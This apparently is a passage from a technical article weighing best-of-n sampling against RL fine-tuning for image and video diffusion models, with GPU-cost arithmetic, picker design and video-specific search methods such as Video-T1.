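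Flash-BoN makes drafts by skipping some of the network's layers and predicting the output of others from earlier steps. Rawal and colleagues tune these shortcuts once for each generator. When the picker rated the drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts ended with a tie for first place, so the method uses the ratings to discard the weaker drafts and then compares the rest in pairs. A picker with 7 billion parameters did better than those with 3 billion or 72 billion. The smallest made more mistakes, and the largest was so slow that it left time for fewer drafts.

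The researchers also used drafts to speed up RL. *Flow-GRPO* normally trains on a random group of images. Their version makes 16 drafts, then trains on full-quality versions of the best six and the worst two. After 60 training steps, it matched the standard method's final score with about a tenth of the gradient steps, and it finished at 0.699 compared with 0.692. The difference in final scores is small, but because training is also faster, reducing the compute needed for sampling doesn't automatically favor best-of-n over RL.

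Elapsed time is also an incomplete measure. Rawal and colleagues reserved one GPU for generation and another for the picker, so a method that took 300 seconds tied up 600 GPU-seconds. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that language-model research generally optimizes compute instead of the performance of the whole serving system. An image service should separately measure how long users wait and how much GPU time it pays for.

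### One image budget worked through

Bhatnagar's measurements for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an A100 give a realistic example. The cost of best-of-n is

n × (generation time + picker time)

For n = 16, best-of-n takes 16 × (1.75 + 0.04) GPU-seconds, or 28.7 when calculated from the unrounded times. One image from the RL-tuned model takes 1.75 GPU-seconds, the same as the base model, because developers can merge the trained weights into the base model. Best-of-16 therefore takes 16.4 times as much GPU time per prompt.

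On Bhatnagar's prompts, automatic judges rated 28.7 seconds of best-of-16 without RL tuning as less accurate than a single image from the RL-tuned model. Using the same time for best-of-16 from the RL-tuned model gave better results than either. Stopping weak candidates early reduced the compute needed for best-of-16, but no setting that Bhatnagar tried matched the RL-tuned model's accuracy.

A user's wait can be much shorter than the total GPU time. Sixteen GPUs could make and score the 16 images in about 2 seconds, though the service would still pay for all 28.7 GPU-seconds. Revision and zero-order search can't use parallel hardware as fully, because each round depends on the previous one.

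RL training saves compute overall only if the service handles enough prompts. Bhatnagar estimates that recovering every 1,000 GPU-hours of training takes about 134,000 prompts that would otherwise use best-of-16. A small service, or one whose prompts have no suitable training reward, may still use less compute overall with best-of-n.

### What changes for video

Making a video takes far more compute than making an image. If a video latent is 20 times as large as an image latent, layers that process each position separately need 20 times the compute, and full attention, which compares every position with every other, needs 400 times the compute. If attention accounts for a tenth of the compute for an image, the video takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 58 times as long. With the image time above, that is about 100 seconds per video, 7 minutes for best-of-4 and 27 minutes for best-of-16.

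Many services could therefore generate only two to four videos per prompt within their compute budget. On image prompts without a position, Bhatnagar's base model needed 3.9 images to match one RL image, even with a perfect picker. If video behaved the same way, best-of-4 would barely match RL with a perfect picker and would fall short with a real one. RL training also takes more compute for video, because it has to generate many videos.

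Picking a video also requires judging motion. A picker that averages the scores of individual frames gives a clip the same score when it runs backwards. For the prompt "a car reverses into a garage", it couldn't distinguish the right clip from one of a car driving out. A team can test for this weakness by reversing or shuffling the frames of good clips and checking whether their scores fall. *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) describes video quality as open-ended and subjective, which makes reward models harder to build. It also notes that stronger reward models can bring disproportionately large gains.

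Slow generation could also make guided search more worthwhile. If a video takes 100 seconds to generate and scoring a preview takes 2, scoring ten previews adds only 20% to the time, compared with 250% in the earlier image example. The time penalty that Rawal and colleagues found could then be much smaller, but they didn't test this on video. They used Wan2.1, a family of video models, to make still images and left video to future work, partly because drafts of a video have to stay consistent over time.

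Some video generators work autoregressively, making a few frames at a time and using the finished frames as input for the next ones. Each finished chunk is sharp and doesn't change, so a picker can score it directly, as it can with partial text, instead of relying on a blurry preview. The program can then discard a bad opening before generating the rest of the clip.

Selecting chunk by chunk could save a lot of compute. Suppose that a clip has eight chunks, each with an independent 50% chance of being good, and that the picker is perfect. Best-of-8 generates 64 chunks and has only a 3% chance of producing a clip that is good throughout. A search that draws eight versions of each chunk and keeps the best one succeeds 97% of the time with the same number of chunks.

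In a real video, later chunks depend on earlier ones. For "a dog jumps over a fence", a beautiful first chunk might show the dog already on the far side, so the jump can't be completed. Keeping several openings reduces this risk. Repeated selection also allows a larger shift from the base model: up to 9.6 nats in the example, by the bound for blockwise selection, compared with 1.2 for best-of-8. If the chosen clips score well chunk by chunk but people dislike them as a whole, the team should score longer stretches.

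*Video-T1* (2025) tests both approaches. It applies best-of-n to six video generators, with between 1 and 30 starting noises. On three autoregressive generators, it also runs a tree search that starts from 1 to 7 noises, branches as the video grows and prunes the weaker branches. Three video reward models pick the outputs, and VBench, a collection of automatic video measures, scores them. The experiments also use VBench as the picker to estimate an upper bound, as a perfect picker does for images. The results for small n are worth checking first, since generating 30 videos would take about 50 minutes in the example above.

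*Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* describes another method, which treats starting noises as a population and improves them by selection, crossover and mutation. The paper also notes that most video methods denoise and score every candidate, then discard the ones they don't select. This waste matters more for video than for images, and the paper proposes recycling those candidates instead.

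None of these search designs replaces a direct test against RL. That test needs a base video model and an RL-tuned version of it. The team should generate as many base videos per prompt as the service could pay for, then have people compare the selected clips with single clips from the RL-tuned model without knowing which is which. People should rate content and motion separately, because a picker that scores individual frames well may improve content without improving motion.
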